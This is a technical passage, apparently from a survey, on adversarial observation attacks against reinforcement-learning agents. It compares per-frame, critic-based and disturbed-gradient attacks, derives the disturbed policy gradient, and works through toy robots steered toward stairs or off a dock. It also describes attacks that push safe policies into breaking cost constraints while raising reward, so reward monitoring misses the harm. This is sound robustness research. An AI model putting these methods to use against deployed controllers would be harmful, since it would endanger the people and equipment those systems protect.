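When the robot from the staircase example has just left the bedroom, it can reach the kitchen in three actions by turning left and taking two steps forward. Turning left has a Q-value of 0.81. Stepping forward into the wall wastes one action, so its Q-value is 0.729, and turning right wastes two, so its Q-value is 0.656. With $T = 1$, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, so $c$ is only about 0.05 even though this is the most important junction in the house. With $T = 0.01$, $c$ is above 0.99.

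Lin and colleagues only matched the damage of the constant attack, so these savings also don't show that timing makes an attack more harmful.

Qiaoben and colleagues proved (Proposition 2) that in some environments, an attacker who chooses when to perturb but uses an undirected attack cannot achieve the worst outcome, whichever optimal policy the victim follows. An undirected attack only pushes the victim away from its usual action. The proof uses another grid world. At the critical square, the victim makes either its usual move or the wrong move that the attack happens to produce. Since the attack ignores rewards, the square worth −1 can be placed in a direction that neither move leads to. In the corridor, the undirected attack might make the robot step into the wall instead of turning left. The robot then never reaches the kitchen, but it never falls down the stairs either, however well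 the attacker times each perturbation.

The proposition applies directly to Kos and Song's attack. It seems wrong to put Lin and colleagues' timed attack in the same category, as Qiaoben and colleagues do, because that attack steers the victim towards its least-preferred action. For a DQN victim, this is the action with the lowest Q-value, which Pattanaik and colleagues also target.

### The assumption that the attack stops

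Pattanaik and colleagues argue that a trained value function contains information about the worst sequence of actions. This is the main attraction of the middle view, but it is only partly true. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return when the victim takes action $a$ and then behaves normally, so an attacker can use it to find the worst single action but not the worst sequence.

An exact calculation for a continuing attack would use the disturbed Q-function, $Q^{\pi_h}$. Value-weighted attacks put the clean one in its place:

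$$Q^{\pi_h}(s,a) \approx Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Qiaoben and colleagues call this the "pessimistic" assumption, because an attacker who makes it expects the attack to achieve little. Writing each Q-value as an immediate reward plus a discounted future gives the size of the error:

$$Q^{\pi_h}(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) = \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^{\pi_h}(s') - V^\pi(s')\big]$$

The error from using the clean Q-function is the discounted damage that the attack will do from the next state onwards. If the attacker strikes only once, the error is zero. The more a continuing attack succeeds, the larger the error. Qiaoben and colleagues base their objection on this, observing that existing attacks often bring the victim's performance closer to that of the worst possible policy than to its normal level.

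Even a large error in the value function is harmless if it is the same for every action, because the attacker only needs to rank the actions correctly. The error is roughly the same for every action when attacks are far apart and the victim recovers quickly. If a robot needs two actions to correct a wrong turn and the next attack comes fifty steps later, that attack will do about the same damage whatever the robot does now.

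A sustained attack guided by an accurate clean Q-function can't raise the victim's return, provided that in every state the attacker brings about actions whose average $Q^\pi$ is no higher than $V^\pi(s)$. Attacking only the first step can't raise the return, attacking the second step as well can't raise it either, and so on through the episode. This is the standard policy improvement theorem with the sign reversed. The critic attack amounts to one round of a longer calculation, in which the attacker would recompute the Q-values for the attacked policy, choose new actions, and repeat.

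The staircase example shows how ignoring later rounds of attack can weaken the critic attack. While the robot faces the bedroom door, its clean Q-value is 0.656 for stepping forward and 0.531 for turning aside. The critic attack therefore turns it aside and keeps it in the bedroom, just as the per-frame attack does, for a return of 0. An attacker who intends to continue would do better to let the robot step forward, towards the stairs, for a return of −0.656. The clean values rank the two actions wrongly for this attacker because they are calculated for a robot that will turn left in the corridor.

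If the robot starts in the corridor, the same attack succeeds. Turning right has the lowest Q-value, and after that each step away from the kitchen is also a step towards the stairs. Value-weighted attacks should therefore work well when actions that cause immediate losses also lead towards the worst outcome, and badly when the victim must first do something useful to reach that outcome.

### Making a safe policy unsafe

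In some tasks the damage that matters is a broken safety constraint rather than lost reward. Safe reinforcement learning gives each step a reward and a cost, such as a penalty for breaking a speed limit, and the policy has to maximise its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a threshold $\kappa$. Liu and colleagues propose two attackers for such policies. The maximum-cost attacker (MC) looks for the observation that leads the victim to the action with the highest cost, as estimated by a Q-function for costs. The maximum-reward attacker (MR) does the same with the ordinary Q-function, and so tries to *raise* the victim's reward.

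Raising the reward is harmful because the best safe policy earns the most reward of all policies that respect the threshold, so any policy that earns more must break it. Liu and colleagues call such policies "tempting". If the attacker's budget is large enough to push an optimal safe policy's reward above what it earns without an attack, the attacked policy is certain to be unsafe, and monitoring only the reward will not reveal the problem.

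They tested this on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots that had to run fast between two boundaries or circle inside a safe zone. MAD often reduced the reward without raising the cost, which they suggest is because a disrupted robot stays away from the dangerous regions. They therefore added an adaptive version, AMAD, which applies MAD only when the expected future cost is high. The table gives average results for victims with no special defence.

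| Task | Clean reward | Clean cost | Cost, AMAD | Cost, MC | Cost, MR | Reward, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 625 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 359 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 714 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 122 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 232 |

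Value-weighted attacks caused far more cost than AMAD did on five of the six tasks. This result is the clearest case for the middle view, because an attacker can't reliably cause a particular kind of harm just by changing the victim's actions.

The table also shows the limits of the guidance. MR caused clearly more cost than MC on three tasks, which would be impossible if MC found the attack with the highest total cost. MC's one-step calculation with a learned critic must therefore fall well short of that maximum. One plausible reason is that well-trained safe policies rarely incur any cost, which leaves little data for learning a cost function.

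The Drone-Circle result is even stranger, because an attack designed to raise the reward cut it from 707 to 122. The policy improvement theorem almost rules this out, even for a sustained attack, if the Q-function is accurate and the search succeeds. Probably either the critic was inaccurate, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' complaint about critics, or the search failed.

Liu and colleagues also derive upper limits on the extra cost, one for an attack on a single step and one for an attack on the whole episode. Let $L\epsilon$ be the largest total variation the attacker can cause in the victim's action probabilities. The limit for the whole episode is then larger by a factor of

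$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $100 + 39{,}600\,L\epsilon$. The 100 corresponds to repeating the one-step attack over the effective horizon, and the second term allows for the attacked policy reaching different states. The second term is larger once $L\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.0025. These are worst-case bounds, not predictions, but they show that even a small disturbance could make changes in the visited states matter more than the individual mistakes.

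*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends the comparison to teams in which the attacker controls the observations of only some agents. The paper argues that the other agents may compensate for a teammate's dangerous action. Its MinMax attack therefore picks the compromised agents' target actions to maximise the critic's value even after the other agents have made the most helpful small adjustment. It then perturbs the compromised agents' observations to induce those actions. MinMax-C uses the cost critic and MinMax-R the reward critic, and both critics evaluate the clean policy.

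The main test used a simulated robot hand controlled by six agents. It covered four training algorithms, each with one, two or three compromised agents, for a total of 12 comparisons. MAD did no better than random noise. It caused a higher cost in four comparisons and a lower cost in five, and neither caused any cost in the other three. MC beat MAD in 11 of the 12, and one of the two MinMax attacks had the highest average cost in every comparison. For instance, with three compromised agents trained by the MAPPO-Lag algorithm, the cost was 0 under MAD, 18.6 under MC and 21.4 under MinMax-C, while the reward stayed slightly above its level without an attack.

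Some of the margins are too small to mean much. With three compromised agents trained by MACPO, MinMax-C reached a cost of 129.8 and random noise reached 128.8, with standard deviations above 40. However, random noise also lowered the reward, so it would be easier to notice.

A larger budget sometimes made the attacks weaker. Against one of the algorithms, with two or three agents compromised, the MinMax attacks were strongest at a budget of about 0.06 and weaker at larger budgets. An attacker with a larger budget can always use a smaller perturbation, so an attack that found the most harmful perturbation would never get weaker as the budget grew.

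## The case for using the attacked policy's own distribution and Q-function

An attacker who perturbs every observation needs values that account for future perturbations. Ying and colleagues worked out what this requires for a universal perturbation $\delta$ by differentiating the attacked policy's return with respect to $\delta$. The resulting gradient contains the disturbed state-action distribution and the disturbed Q-function, both of which the simpler attacks replace with other quantities.

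### The disturbed decision process

A $\delta$-disturbed Markov decision process is an ordinary one with $\delta$ added to its definition: $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, R, P, \gamma, \delta)$. The victim sees $s + \delta$ in place of the true state $s$ and, as with any fixed attack, behaves exactly like the attacked policy, here $\pi_\delta(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s + \delta)$, in the original process. Write $P_\delta$ and $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ for probabilities and averages while the attack is on, and $d_\delta$ for the discounted state distribution of $\pi_\delta$. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that minimises the disturbed return:

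$$J_\delta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\delta,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s + \delta)}\big[R(s,a)\big]$$

The paper prints $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ in this formula by mistake. Taken literally, it would combine the states a disturbed robot reaches with the actions an undisturbed robot would take there. The gradient formula later in the paper has the correct version.

The disturbed Q-function $Q_\delta(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the attack continues at every later step. The disturbed value function $V_\delta(s)$ averages it over the actions that the attacked victim takes. Together they satisfy the disturbed Bellman equation:

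$$V_\delta(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s + \delta) \, Q_\delta(s,a)$$

$$Q_\delta(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \, V_\delta(s')$$

Zhang and colleagues had already proved the same equations for any fixed attack $h(s)$. An attacker who knows the dynamics can solve them for a given $\delta$ to calculate the damage it does. To find a better $\delta$, the attacker needs the gradient.

### The gradient, line by line

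The derivation starts from the equation for $V_\delta$. Both factors in the sum depend on $\delta$, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla V_\delta(s) = \sum_a Q_\delta(s,a) \, \nabla \pi(a \mid s + \delta) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid s + \delta) \, \nabla Q_\delta(s,a)$$

All gradients here are with respect to $\delta$. The rewards and the transition probabilities don't depend on $\delta$, so differentiating the equation for $Q_\delta$ leaves only the future value:

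$$\nabla Q_\delta(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \, \nabla V_\delta(s')$$

Write $g(s)$ for the sum $\sum_a Q_\delta(s,a) \nabla \pi(a \mid s+\delta)$. Then

$$\nabla V_\delta(s) = g(s) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\nabla V_\delta(s_1) \mid s_0 = s\big]$$

This has the form of a Bellman equation in which $g$ takes the place of the reward. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

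$$\nabla V_\delta(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[g(s_0) + \gamma g(s_1) + \gamma^2 g(s_2) + \dots\big]$$

Each substitution multiplies the leftover term by another $\gamma$, so it shrinks to nothing. The next step is to average over starting states and collect the terms that belong to the same state. State $s$ then has a total weight of $\sum_t \gamma^t P_\delta(s_t = s)$, which is $d_\delta(s)/(1-\gamma)$:

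$$\nabla J_\delta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d_\delta(s) \sum_a Q_\delta(s,a) \, \nabla \pi(a \mid s + \delta)$$

Finally, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ turns the sum over actions into an average over the actions that the attacked victim really takes:

$$\nabla J_\delta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\delta,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s + \delta)}\big[Q_\delta(s,a) \, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s + \delta)\big]$$

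Ying and colleagues call this the disturbed policy gradient. It is the standard policy gradient theorem, which many training algorithms use, with the perturbation $\delta$ in place of the network's weights. Training moves the weights along the gradient to raise the return, while the attacker moves $\delta$ against the gradient to lower the return.

The formula contains no derivative of the dynamics, so the attacker doesn't need a model of the environment. The attacker can compute $\nabla \log \pi$ with white-box access and get the states and actions from rollouts recorded during the attack, but still has to estimate $Q_\delta$.

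The attack's gradient depends only on the differences between Q-values in the same state, because the action probabilities add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0. The attacker can subtract $V_\delta$ from every Q-value in a state and use the disturbed advantage $A_\delta = Q_\delta - V_\delta$ instead of $Q_\delta$, which usually makes estimates from samples less noisy.

### One shared perturbation or one for each state

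Li and colleagues derived the corresponding gradient for an attacker who can choose a different perturbation $\vartheta_s$ in each state, so that $h(s) = s + \vartheta_s$. For one particular state $s_i$ it comes to

$$\nabla_{\vartheta_{s_i}} J(\pi_h) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \, d^{\pi_h}(s_i) \sum_a Q^{\pi_h}(s_i, a) \, \nabla \pi(a \mid s_i + \vartheta_{s_i})$$

In this version the state distribution only multiplies the sum by a positive number, so it can change the gradient's length but not its direction. The disturbed Q-function alone determines the direction in which to push the observation. The distribution also determines which states the attacker learns about, because a state that never occurs in the rollouts contributes no data. Li and colleagues remark that after sampling, the search for the strongest attack splits into a separate problem for each state.

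A universal perturbation doesn't allow this split. Its gradient sums contributions from all states, which can have opposite signs, and the state distribution determines how much each one counts. Suppose $\delta$ is a single number, and raising it slightly would raise the return at a rate of 1 in bedroom frames and lower it at a rate of 3 in bathroom frames. If the robot spends 90% of a clean run in the bedroom and 10% in the bathroom, the average rate is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, so the attacker lowers $\delta$. If the attack makes the robot spend half its time in each room, the average rate is $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$, so the attacker should raise $\delta$. An attacker using clean rollouts would therefore lower $\delta$ instead of raising it, even if every Q-value were exact.

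The two kinds of attack also differ in what counts as the best attack. With a free choice in every state, one attack minimises the value of all states at once. Zhang and colleagues proved that its value function is the solution of

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V^*(s')\Big]$$

and that repeated substitution converges to it. A universal perturbation has no such equation, since the best $\delta$ for a robot that starts in the bedroom may be a poor one for a robot that starts in the hall. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, noted the same difference in ordinary training. An optimal policy is best from every starting state, but the best policy within a restricted class may do badly from a different start.

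The per-state gradient is easy to misuse. The algorithm that Li and colleagues analyse moves each perturbation by the sign of $\hat{Q} \, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid \hat{s})$, where $\hat{Q}$ is the return observed after a sampled action. If all returns are positive, the sign doesn't depend on $\hat{Q}$, so an update from a single sample pushes the victim away from the action it has just taken, whether that action was good or bad. Replacing $\hat{Q}$ with the advantage restores the information about value, because the advantage is negative for actions worse than average.

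### What each attack substitutes

The exact gradient makes it possible to compare attacks by what they put in place of $d_\delta$ and $Q_\delta$. At first sight an attack without a value function seems to have nothing in place of $Q_\delta$. But the naive universal attack minimises the average probability of the victim's preferred action $a^*$, and its gradient is

$$\sum_s d^\pi(s) \, \nabla \pi(a^*(s) \mid s + \delta)$$

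Apart from a constant factor, this is the exact formula with the attacked policy's distribution replaced by the clean one, and its Q-function replaced by an invented one that is 1 for the preferred action and 0 for every other action.

MAD also implicitly uses an invented Q-function. Maximising $D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}))$ is equivalent to minimising $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid \hat{s})$, whose gradient weights each action by $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid \hat{s})$. This weight takes the place of the Q-value, so an action counts as more valuable the more the attack has already reduced its probability.

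| Attack | States that count | Value of each action | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, clean rollouts | $d^\pi$ | 1 for the preferred action, 0 for the rest | Rewards, and the states reached only under attack |
| Victim's Q, clean rollouts | $d^\pi$ | $Q^\pi$ | Later perturbations, and the states reached only under attack |
| Victim's Q, disturbed rollouts | $d_\delta$ | $Q^\pi$ | Later perturbations |
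| Both disturbed quantities | $d_\delta$ | $Q_\delta$ | Nothing |

The attack in the third row is a sensible compromise, and Ying and colleagues allow it as an option in one of their algorithms. Attacks that compute a fresh perturbation at each step, such as MAD and the critic attack, also use the right states automatically, because they run on whatever state the victim has reached. This is only partly true of Robust Sarsa, which attacks the states the victim reaches but fits its Q-function to clean rollouts. When the attack takes the victim to states unlike any in those rollouts, the Q-function has to extrapolate.

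If $\delta = 0$, the attacked policy is the victim's ordinary policy, so $d_0 = d^\pi$ and $Q_0 = Q^\pi$, and every attack in the table except the unweighted one uses the exact gradient. An attacker with clean rollouts and an accurate copy of the victim's Q-function therefore takes the first small step in the right direction. The unweighted attack can take even this first step in the wrong direction. If the robot spends most of its run choosing between equally good routes, those frames outweigh the few at the top of the stairs.

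For a perfectly optimal victim, the exact gradient at $\delta = 0$ is zero because no perturbation can raise the victim's return, which makes $\delta = 0$ a maximum. The attacker therefore has to start from a small random perturbation. Real victims are rarely optimal, and many keep some randomness in their actions, but the gradient for a well-trained victim may still be very small.

### A worked example

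Take $\gamma = 1$, so that the return is the plain sum of rewards. A delivery robot starts in a yard, state $s_0$, and has four actions:

- $a$ takes it to the front entrance, where the episode ends with a reward of +10.
- $e$ takes it to an equally good entrance at the opposite end of the yard, also for +10.
- $d$ takes it to a side gate, where the episode ends with +7.
- $b$ takes it onto a loading dock, state $c$, for no reward.

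On the dock, the victim normally steps back and ends the episode with +9, but an attack can make it step off the edge and receive −100. Without an attack, the victim always takes $a$. The attacker's budget is large enough to make it take $e$, $d$ or $b$ in the yard, and of these, $e$ changes the action distribution most.

| Action in the yard | Victim's Q | Disturbed Q |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 | 10 |
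| $e$ | 10 | 10 |
| $d$ | 7 | 7 |
| $b$ | 9 | −100 |

The per-frame attack induces $e$, the largest possible change in behaviour. The robot drives to the wrong end of the yard but still earns 10, so the attack does no damage. The victim's Q-function values $d$ at 7 and $b$ at 9, so an attacker who uses it induces $d$, for a return of 7. An attacker who uses the disturbed Q-function, which accounts for the attack already in place on the dock, induces $b$, for a return of −100.

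The victim's Q-function is correct on the dock, where it gives stepping off a value of −100 and stepping back a value of 9. An attacker who used it would push the robot off the edge if the robot ever got there. The mistake is one step earlier, in the yard, where the value of 9 for $b$ is calculated as if the robot will not be attacked on the dock. This attacker therefore never sends the robot there.

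Clean rollouts never visit $c$, because the victim goes straight to the front entrance. Rollouts recorded during the value-weighted attack don't visit it either, because that attack sends the robot to the side gate. Both versions of the attack that use the victim's Q therefore end with a return of 7.

### Measuring the damage exactly

A result from Kakade and Langford, now known as the performance-difference lemma, provides a check on these figures. It relates the returns of any two policies. For the victim and the attacked policy it reads

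$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_h},\; a \sim \pi_h}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

The advantages come from the victim's clean value function, while the states and actions come from the attacked policy.

The proof takes a few lines. On average over the next state, the advantage of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is

$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

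If we multiply this by $\gamma^t$ and sum it along a disturbed rollout, all the value terms except $V^\pi(s_0)$ cancel in pairs. For example, $\gamma V^\pi(s_1)$ is added at the first step and subtracted at the second. This leaves the sum of discounted rewards minus $V^\pi(s_0)$. Averaged over rollouts, the sum of discounted rewards is the attacked policy's return, and $V^\pi(s_0)$ is the victim's return.

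For episodes of at most $H$ steps without discounting, the advantages simply add up. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* sets this version as an exercise, and the same cancellation proves it:

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_h}\big[A^\pi_t(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

In the yard, action $b$ has an advantage of $9 - 10 = -1$. On the dock, stepping off has an advantage of $-100 - 9 = -109$. The total is −110, which matches the fall in return from 10 to −100. An attacker who weights the same advantages by the clean state distribution gives the dock zero weight and gets −1, so $d$, at −3, looks more damaging. Kakade and Langford call this discrepancy a "measure mismatch".

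The lemma seems to suggest that the attacker can do without the disturbed Q-function, because the victim's own advantages give the exact damage once the states are right. This works for measuring the damage of a given attack. It doesn't work for improving the attack, because a change in $\delta$ also changes the states. Differentiating the lemma shows what goes missing:

$$\nabla J_\delta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \Big[\sum_s d_\delta(s) \sum_a Q^\pi(s,a) \nabla \pi(a \mid s+\delta) + \sum_s \nabla d_\delta(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\delta) A^\pi(s,a)\Big]$$

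An attacker who uses the victim's Q-function on disturbed rollouts computes the sum that contains $\nabla \pi$ but omits the sum that contains $\nabla d_\delta$. The omitted sum is the benefit of steering the victim towards states where later perturbations will do more harm. The disturbed Q-function includes that benefit, so the exact gradient written with it needs no separate term.

The lemma also holds with the policies exchanged, so the loss equals the average *disturbed* advantage of the victim's normal actions over *clean* states. In the example, the clean rollout consists of taking $a$ in the yard, which has a disturbed advantage of $10 - (-100) = 110$. An attacker who had the disturbed Q-function could therefore measure the damage from clean recordings alone, but learning that function usually requires disturbed rollouts or a model of the dynamics.

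### How quickly the clean values go wrong

Suppose the attacker in the example strikes at each step only with probability $\alpha$. If each strike in the yard induces $d$, the average loss is $3\alpha$. If it induces $b$, the robot loses 1 with probability $\alpha$, and it loses a further 109 if a second strike follows on the dock, which happens with probability $\alpha^2$. The average loss is then

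$$\alpha + 109\,\alpha^2$$

The victim's Q-function accounts for the $\alpha$ term in the loss from $b$ but not the $109\,\alpha^2$ term. It is a good guide when strikes are rare, because $d$ does more damage than $b$ as long as $\alpha$ is below $2/109$, or about 1.8%. Above that, $b$ does more damage, and with a strike at every step the loss is 110 from $b$ and 3 from $d$.

Kakade and Langford proved a general bound of this kind. They wanted to know how far a training algorithm can safely move from an old policy towards a new one, and they studied a mixture that follows the new policy with probability $\alpha$ at each step. An attack that strikes at random produces exactly such a mixture. Let $L$ be the average cost of a strike, measured with the victim's Q-function over clean states, and let $M$ be the largest size this cost (or gain) reaches in any state. The clean calculation predicts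 a total loss of $\alpha L/(1-\gamma)$. By their argument, the true loss differs from this by at most

$$\frac{\alpha M}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{2\alpha\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}$$

The factor on the left is the loss if every strike did the maximum damage, and the fraction on the right is the possible error relative to that loss. When the attacker strikes at one step in a hundred, the fraction is about 0.17 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.99 for $\gamma = 0.99$. When the attacker strikes at every step, it rises to 1.8 and 1.98 respectively. With a long horizon, even an occasional attack can make the clean prediction useless. These are worst cases, but Kakade and Langford state that an environment with only two states can reach their limit for every $\alpha$.

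### When the attack reverses the ranking of actions

The dock is an extreme case, because the attacker completely controls the victim's action. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) constructed examples in which the attacker can only shift the victim's action probabilities by a limited amount. They call attacks that don't plan ahead "myopic" and contrast them with an attacker who leads the victim into a trap.

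In one of their constructions, with numbers filled in, the victim starts in a room where it either stops, for a reward of 5, or continues to a second room. There it gets a reward of +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so the second room is worth 8. The victim continues with probability 0.6, so its clean return is $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 5 = 6.8$. The attacker can shift the probabilities by 0.3 in the first room and by 0.5 in the second.

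In the second room, the attacker cuts the probability of the good outcome to 0.4, which makes the room worth −2. In the first room, the victim prefers to continue, and continuing also has the higher clean Q-value. A per-frame attack and an attack that favours the action with the lowest clean Q-value therefore both reduce the probability of continuing to 0.3, for a return of $0.3 \times (-2) + 0.7 \times 5 = 2.9$. The strongest attack instead raises that probability to 0.9, for a return of −1.3.

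The attack lowers the value of the second room from 8 to −2, making it worse than stopping, which is worth 5. Sun and colleagues proved that for any victim policy in an environment with this structure, rewards can be chosen so that the per-frame attack is weaker than the strongest attack. They gave a similar construction for attacks that target the action with the lowest clean Q-value.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, illustrate such a reversal with a traveller who can cross a deep valley by a short, narrow bridge or by a wide one slightly further away. The narrow bridge is the better choice in clear weather and the worse one in fog. They agree that using the attacked policy's Q-function produces a stronger attack, but for practical reasons they use the victim's Q-function in their own attacks.

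### From the gradient to a strong attack

The disturbed policy gradient is a correct formula for the slope of $J_\delta$. Ying and colleagues conclude from it that the naive universal attack is not optimal, which is right in the sense that the naive attack follows a different slope. But an attacker who tries to use the correct formula won't necessarily do better.

The disturbed Q-function is hard to estimate because it depends on $\delta$, so estimates go out of date whenever the attacker changes $\delta$. Ying and colleagues note that observed returns are a noisy substitute and that a network would need retraining after every change. The victim's Q-function stays the same throughout the attack. While $\delta$ is small and the two functions are still close, a precise estimate of the victim's Q-function may well give a better step than a noisy estimate of the disturbed one, even though the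 disturbed one is the correct function to use.

The gradient is also local, because it depends on Q-values under the current attack. In the yard, $b$ has a value of −100 only if the attack makes the robot fall off the dock. If the current attack doesn't disturb the robot there, the disturbed Q-value of $b$ is still 9, and an attacker with perfect estimates also prefers $d$. It prefers $b$ only when the probability of a fall, once the robot is on the dock, exceeds 2 in 109. To raise that probability, the attacker needs data from the dock, but each gradient step towards $d$ makes the robot visit the dock less often.

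Kakade and Langford described this trap in training. In a two-state example, a policy improved its behaviour in one state, which reduced its visits to the other from one step in five to about one in ten million. Learning there almost stopped, and the average reward stayed on a long plateau. In a second example with a chain of 50 states, a policy acting at random would need about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal even once, and any sensible estimate of the gradient would be zero until then. That estimate is close to the gradient's true size but gives no information about its direction.

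Their remedy was to start runs from a wide range of states. An attacker with a simulator can do this, for instance by placing the robot on the dock and perturbing its observations there, but one who can only watch a deployed robot has to wait for it to reach the dock on its own.

The equation for $V^*$ from Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers every state, whether or not the victim visits it. One round of substitution gives the dock its value of −100, and the next passes that value back to the yard. But solving the equation requires known dynamics, a manageable number of states and an exact search over perturbations in each state. The equation also doesn't apply to a universal perturbation, where a single $\delta$ would have to send the robot to the dock and then make it step off. Such a $\delta$ may not exist within the budget.

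For neural-network victims, no theorem guarantees that gradient descent finds the global minimum. Ying and colleagues describe $J_\delta$ as non-convex, so it can have several separate minima. Li and colleagues prove a convergence result for training against a strong attacker, but they assume that the attacker's sampled objective is strongly convex within the budget, which rules out separate minima.

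The argument also does not establish how large the advantage is in any given task. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports a case in which the disturbed quantities seem to add nothing. The agent moves in half-unit steps through a continuous map five units square. Each step carries a penalty of 1, one region holds gold and two hold bombs. The attacker can shift the observed position by up to 0.25 in each coordinate. The table gives average returns for ten undefended agents, with the standard deviation between agents.

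| Attack | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 4.08 ± 1.17 |
| Per-frame, ten gradient steps | 4.06 ± 0.68 |
| Search over 32 false positions, scored by the victim's Q | −20.75 ± 9.09 |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | −18.12 ± 9.88 |

The per-frame attack changed the agent's action in 28% of the states it visited but barely affected the return. A one-step search using the agent's own Q-function greatly reduced the return, and an attacker trained for 40,000 steps on the whole episode did no more damage. This doesn't show that the one-step search was optimal, because the trained attacker could choose among only 25 shifts in each state and may not have found the best strategy.

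The layout of the task probably helped the one-step search. Each wasted step immediately lowers the agent's return and leaves the agent where the attacker can waste the next step. In a task like this, an attacker gains a great deal from using values at all, but may gain little more from using the disturbed values.

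## Training the attacker on the environment it attacks

Attackers usually obtain the disturbed quantities by training a second agent, with ordinary reinforcement learning, to produce the false observations. This agent trains against the victim in the victim's own environment. Its training data therefore come from the states that the attacked policy visits, and the values it learns include the effect of later perturbations.

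### The attacker's decision problem

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, described the attack as a Markov decision process of its own. The victim's weights never change, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The new process has these parts:

- The state is the true state $s$.
- The attacker's action is the false observation $\hat{s}$, which must come from the set $B(s)$ of observations within the budget.
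- The next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) P(s' \mid s, a)$.
- The reward is minus the victim's expected reward, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) R(s,a)$.

An attack is a policy for this process, and the attack with the highest return leaves the victim with the lowest return. Russo and Proutiere suggest that the attacker could instead be rewarded for driving the system into particular states, or for the energy that the victim uses.

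Zhang and colleagues proved the equivalence in 2020 for any budget set $B(s)$. Their proof lets the attacker show the victim any state but penalizes the attacker heavily for going outside the budget. If the victim's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of more than 10 is enough, because no later gain can make up for it. Practical attacks instead clip the perturbation to keep it within the budget.

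Because this is an ordinary decision process, standard theory implies that a strongest attack exists and that the attacker doesn't need to randomise. It is enough to choose one fixed false observation for each true state.

### Solving the problem exactly

An attacker who knows the dynamics can solve the equation for $V^*$, the victim's value under the strongest attack, by repeated substitution. Each round applies the Bellman operator $\mathcal{L}$ to a table of values $V$:

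$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s') \Big]$$

For each state, the attacker tries every false observation within the budget, works out what the victim would do and what would follow, and keeps the lowest value. One pass through all the states is a sweep, and $V^*$ is the table of values that a sweep leaves unchanged.

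The sweeps converge for the following reason. Take two tables, $V_1$ and $V_2$, that differ by at most $D$ in any state. For a given false observation, the rewards are the same under both tables, and the remaining term is $\gamma$ times an average of next-state values, so the two results differ by at most $\gamma D$. If the value of each option changes by at most $\gamma D$, so does the value of the lowest one. Therefore

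$$\|\mathcal{L}V_1 - \mathcal{L}V_2\|_\infty \le \gamma \, \|V_1 - V_2\|_\infty$$

Setting $V_2 = V^*$ shows that each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. Cutting the error to 1% of its starting size therefore takes at most 44 sweeps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

If the attacker starts from the victim's clean value function $V^\pi$, the first sweep is the critic attack. After $k$ sweeps, the table holds the lowest return the attacker can cause by perturbing $k$ observations and then stopping.

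In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the victim's clean value is 100 in every state. One sweep lowers it only to 99, a second lowers it to 98.01, and further sweeps bring it towards the true value under attack, which is 0. The critic attack already finds the right false observations here and only underestimates the damage. In the delivery robot example, though, the second sweep changes the attacker's choice from the side gate to the dock.

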